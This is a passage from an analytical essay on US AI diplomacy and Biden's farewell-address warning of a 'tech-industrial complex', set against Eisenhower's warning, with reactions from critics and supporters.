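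Countries that are behind in AI may also suspect that the leading country's rules are meant to keep them behind. At a Security Council meeting in December 2024, Russia warned against "West-Led Rules", in the words of the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*. Russia has its own reasons for saying so, but President Lazarus Chakwera of Malawi had worried in September that AI was giving some nations unfair advantages.

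Kamala Harris gave the administration's reply on October 30, 2023, when Biden signed his AI order. She said that American companies led the world in AI and that America could "build global consensus in a way that no other country can" (Biden and Harris, *Remarks by President Biden and Vice President Harris*). Her argument has some merit, because rules for the most advanced systems would mean little if the country that builds most of them stayed out. A country that is well ahead can also stop to test its systems, which a country that is barely ahead may feel unable to do. The data center order showed how building faster could also serve safety, because companies that leased federal land would have to tighten their security and evaluate the models they developed there for national security risks.

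The resolution is the best evidence for Harris's argument, since the United States wrote a text that no country voted against and that China co-sponsored. But it required so little that it cannot show whether the same countries would accept a rule that slowed them down. Biden's two claims are compatible if the leading country is willing to give up part of its lead for safety. He never said how much of the lead he would give up, or whether he would choose the lead or safety if he could not have both.

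### What Washington told the UN after Biden

Harris's argument also depends on the leading country wanting shared rules, and Donald Trump's administration did not. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI (Axios, 2025). He called existential risk an "ideological fixation", as he did climate "catastrophism", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. That year the United States also told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that efforts to control AI through the UN were "counterproductive".

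Trump repeated the message to the General Assembly on September 22, 2026, rejecting any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). The next day the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. At the meeting, Kratsios warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). China, by contrast, is open to UN oversight, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). CSIS attributes this openness partly to a wish to blunt America's lead.

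Trump's government was open to some cooperation. A State Department official said in June 2026 that there was value in coordinating on "real-world harms" (Nextgov, 2026, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'*). In September, after Xi visited Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold talks on the subject in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). This cooperation is closer to what Biden did in Lima than to what he asked of the General Assembly.

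The UN consensus of March 2024 no longer holds. In November 2026 a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft on the UN's role in AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States objected that the text favored particular technologies. This time the European Union also objected, and Japan, Norway and Switzerland voted against it.

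## The farewell address and the "tech-industrial complex"

Two days after his State Department speech, Biden gave his farewell address. He began at 8 p.m. on January 15, 2025, in the Oval Office, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *Farewell Address to the Nation* (2025), and spoke for about 15 minutes. He warned of a "tech-industrial complex", his phrase for a dangerous combination of technology, wealth and political power. He then made his last major statement on AI as president, in about 130 words.

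### From oligarchy to social media

Biden's *'I Want to Warn the Country'* (2025), the full text of the address, opens with a ceasefire in Gaza, the Statue of Liberty and a list of his achievements. Biden then turned to his concerns, starting with the concentration of power among "a very few ultrawealthy people". He said that "an oligarchy is taking shape in America", and that it threatened democracy, basic rights and everyone's fair chance to get ahead. Americans had faced this before, he said, when they stood up to the "robber barons" more than a century ago and broke up their trusts. He said they had made the wealthy play by the same rules as everybody else without punishing them.

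After a passage on climate change, Biden praised American leadership in technology, then said, "We see the same dangers in the concentration of technology, power and wealth." He quoted President Dwight Eisenhower's 1961 warning about the military-industrial complex and said he was "equally concerned about the potential rise of a tech-industrial complex".

Biden did not define the phrase, so readers have to infer its meaning from the surrounding sentences. He used it just after talking about concentrated power, and then said that Americans were "being buried under an avalanche of misinformation and disinformation", that the free press was crumbling and that social media was "giving up on fact-checking". He also said that editors were disappearing, though CBS News has "errors" and DW's *Joe Biden warns against rising 'oligarchy' in final speech* (2025) has "pillars". He wanted the country to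 hold social media platforms accountable.

He turned to AI only after that, beginning with "Meanwhile", and called it the most consequential technology of the age and "perhaps of all time". "Meanwhile" introduces a parallel subject, so it would be an odd choice if AI were his main example of the complex. He also mentioned no company, owner or fortune in the AI passage. Some coverage also treated the subjects separately. ABC News' *Five things to know about Biden's farewell address* paired "tech-industrial complex" with social media, and DW gave AI its own heading.

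Still, the two subjects overlap. Right after the AI passage, Biden said it would be up to the country's institutions and people "to confront these powerful forces", a phrase that could cover everything he had just described. Google and Meta both build AI and run online platforms. A listener could reasonably conclude that AI would make the tech-industrial complex more powerful, but Biden did not make that argument.

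### What he said about AI

Biden said that nothing offered "more profound possibilities and risks" than AI for the economy, security, society and humanity. He had been naming the first three since April 2023, but he didn't usually use a term as broad as humanity. He hoped AI could help end cancer "as we know it". He also said that without safeguards it could create new threats to Americans' rights, way of life, privacy, work and national defense.

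He did not explain how any of these threats would come about. He left out deepfakes and biological weapons, which he had raised at the United Nations four months earlier, and discussed misinformation as a social media problem.

In *After Biden's "Tech-Industrial Complex" Warning, Trump Has an Opportunity* (2025), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, wrote that Biden had characterized AI as an existential threat to humanity. That overstates what Biden said in the address. He said AI held both possibilities and risks for humanity, and he did not mention extinction. He used the phrase "existential threat" about climate change.

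He also said that in the age of AI it was "more important than ever that the people must govern". This resembles his 2023 line at the UN about governing technology rather than being governed by it. Because the speech was about oligarchy, he probably meant that citizens, not a wealthy few, should decide. The words could also refer to the risk of losing control of AI, but nothing else in the passage supports that reading.

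Finally, he said that "America — not China — must lead the world in the development of A.I." This was hard to reconcile with his warning about concentrated power, because large American technology companies were doing much of the work that kept the country ahead. Helping America lead would also tend to make their owners richer and more powerful. A government can limit that effect by attaching conditions to its help or by giving some of it to smaller companies and universities, but Biden did not suggest either in the speech.

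He then listed his reforms:

- make billionaires pay more tax
- get "dark money", or hidden campaign funding, out of politics
- set 18-year terms and stronger ethics rules for the Supreme Court
- ban members of Congress from trading stocks
- amend the Constitution so that presidents have no immunity for crimes committed in office

None of these concerned AI or targeted technology companies in particular. The first two would have addressed the political influence of rich people, including those who made their money in technology. But Biden proposed no law to create the safeguards he had just said AI needed, and Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 five days later.

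### Eisenhower's warning

Eisenhower, a former general, gave his own farewell address on January 17, 1961, during the Cold War. He said that the United States had had no armaments industry until the Second World War but now had a vast, permanent one. He added that three and a half million people were directly engaged in defense, and that the country spent more on military security each year than the net income of all its corporations (National Archives, *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address (1961)*).

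Eisenhower thought the country needed an arms industry, but he feared that arms makers and the armed forces together would gain "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought" over the government.

Biden quoted Eisenhower accurately on "the disastrous rise of misplaced power" but made a slightly different claim. Eisenhower described a military-industrial complex that already existed and warned about what it might do. Biden warned of the "potential rise" of a tech-industrial complex, although he said an oligarchy was already taking shape.

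The comparison works well in some ways. Each president warned about an industry that he also thought the country needed against a rival power. Each also relied on the public, Eisenhower on an "alert and knowledgeable citizenry" and Biden on Americans whose turn it was "to stand guard".

The comparison is weaker on where the money comes from. Eisenhower described a government buying weapons from the arms industry. Biden's phrase has no obvious place for the government, because "tech" and "industrial" both describe companies, and his concern was that private fortunes would buy political power. The New Republic's *How the Tech World Turned Evil* puts a year's investment in AI at $670 billion, all of it private. A president could shrink Eisenhower's complex by cutting the defense budget, but has no such direct control over private investment.

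Military technology companies fit Eisenhower's model better. UnHerd, an opinion website, discussed Anduril, which builds autonomous drones and missiles, and Palantir, whose software helps armies and intelligence agencies analyze data. Biden did not mention military contractors in his warning.

Eisenhower also gave a less quoted warning that is closer to the subject of AI. He said that research had become costly, that the federal government was paying for more and more of it, and that for every old blackboard there were now "hundreds of new electronic computers". He worried that government money would come to dominate scholars, but also that public policy could become "the captive of a scientific-technological elite".

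That second worry is about people who gain power because they understand things that officials do not. It would have suited Biden, who had asked AI executives to "educate us" in 2023. However, Eisenhower was describing research that depended heavily on federal money, not billionaires with their own companies. Biden did not use the passage, but TechRadar's *Quote of the day by US President Dwight D Eisenhower* applied it to Silicon Valley in August 2026.

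### Whom he meant

Biden did not name the people he was warning about. In Tausche's *Biden warned of oligarchs*, CNN wrote that his targets "seemed clear" and identified them as Trump and Elon Musk. DW thought he was aiming at Musk and Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg. Reuters, in *Joe Biden takes aim at 'tech industrial complex', echoing Eisenhower*, took the oligarchy to be "a few tech billionaires".

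There were good reasons to think of these men. Musk had put about a quarter of a billion dollars into electing Trump, according to Tausche. Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos of Amazon had donated to Trump's inaugural committee and visited him in Florida, as Miller, Megerian and Long (2025) reported in *Biden uses farewell address to warn an ultra-wealthy 'oligarchy'*. Five days after the speech, all three had front-row seats at the inauguration, according to Putterman (2025), in *Is the United States turning into an oligarchy?*

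The wording of the speech points most directly to Zuckerberg. Meta had just announced that it would effectively end its commitment to fact-checking, a decision Biden had called "really shameful", according to the Columbia Journalism Review. The case that Biden meant Musk rests more on events in the preceding months than on the speech itself.

### Praise and objections

Senator Bernie Sanders, who had warned of oligarchy for decades, thanked Biden for his choice of words. Adam Green of the Progressive Change Campaign Committee, a left-wing group, predicted that people would feel the warning "for years". The Associated Press reported both reactions in *Progressives are frustrated by Biden's final-days warning of billionaire influence* (2025).

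Others on the left thought the speech came far too late. "Now he tells us," wrote Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat who said he had pressed for such a speech for four years. Nina Turner, who had helped lead Sanders's last presidential campaign, called it "cowardly" for Biden to speak out with only days left in office. The Associated Press found no earlier remarks in the White House archives in which Biden used "oligarchy" to describe American politics. Miller and colleagues added that he had done little in office to advance the reforms he listed.

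Andrew Bates, a White House spokesman, replied that the speech was in line with values that had brought working Americans their biggest gains since the New Deal. That answer addressed Biden's economic record but did not explain why he had waited. Biden's antitrust record is a better defense, because he had acted against the market power of technology companies well before he warned about their political power. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, noted that two of his officials, Jonathan Kanter and Lina Khan, had spent four years fighting corporate consolidation. ITIF, which disliked the policy, complained of "multiple major lawsuits" against Google, Apple, Amazon and others.

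The charge that he had also relied on them is harder to answer. In 2020 the technology industry gave 98% of its donations to Democrats, according to The New Republic. In 2024, GZERO Media's *Joe Biden starts to campaign on AI* described a new Microsoft data center as one of a series of investments his administration was promoting. A few weeks earlier, officials had helped arrange Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42, an Emirati company that had promised to restrict its ties with China.

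Critics pointed first to the order Biden had signed the day before the speech, which offered companies leases on federal land for AI data centers. *The tech oligarchy has been here for years* (2025), from Blood in the Machine, a newsletter about AI and labor, said that OpenAI's Sam Altman had asked the White House for nearly the same thing the previous September. *This Late-Breaking Biden Executive Order Could Further Empower the AI Oligarchy*, published by High Country News and reprinted by Mother Jones, argued that the order would mainly benefit the people Biden was warning about, such as Altman, Musk, Zuckerberg and Bezos.

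The same article also credited Biden with requiring the developers to build their own clean power, and added that he had no obvious favor to win because he was about to leave politics for good. That is a fair defense of his motives, but the companies would gain from the land regardless.

The charge fits Musk less well, because the administration had kept him at a distance. Tausche reported that the White House did not invite him to a 2021 electric vehicle event because Tesla's workers had no union. By January 2025, some officials wondered whether this treatment had encouraged him to back Trump.

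Conservatives objected to the warning. Scott Bessent, Trump's billionaire nominee for Treasury secretary, pointed out at his confirmation hearing that Biden had just given the Presidential Medal of Freedom to two people who might qualify as oligarchs. The Associated Press identified them as George Soros, a major Democratic donor, and Ralph Lauren, the fashion designer. The Daily Signal's *What Biden Gets Wrong About 'Oligarchs'* defended the technology billionaires as "can-do" people who had built useful things. But Biden's complaint was about power, and he had said that people "should be able to make as much as they can" so long as they played by the same rules.

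ITIF argued that business leaders should meet any incoming government, and asked where the critics had been when President Obama dined with technology executives. The comparison with Obama is reasonable as far as the meetings are concerned. Tiffany Muller of End Citizens United, which campaigns against big money in politics, conceded that both parties raised money from billionaires and that Kamala Harris had raised more in total than Trump. She argued that Trump differed by giving his donors "major positions within the federal government".

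### The phrase after January 2025

Some writers soon made the connection with AI that Biden had left open. In February 2025 the Prindle Institute (2025), an ethics center, used his warning about the tech-industrial complex to ask whether technology companies threatened democracy, "especially given the emergence of AI". ITIF had already used the phrase in a headline, but to argue that Trump should make a fresh start with Silicon Valley.

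Others described the same concentration of power as oligarchy. In a law review article, Cohen (2025) set out a theory of "tech oligarchy" and argued that its power came partly from how technology companies are governed and partly from the public's dependence on their services. By spring 2026, *How the AI oligarchy devoured America* (2026), in Mother Jones, had made AI itself the subject.

Democrats were still arguing about how to treat these companies during the 2026 midterm campaign. Juleanna Glover, a former adviser to Musk, urged them to leave alone the technology giants other than Musk's, according to *Can Democrats afford to take on Big Tech?*, an August article on the website of Rep. Lieu, a Democrat (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026). In 2020 she had tried to get Biden's campaign to call Musk, but it ignored her. In September, Obama urged the party to make AI a campaign issue, according to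 Fortune's *While Barack Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026).
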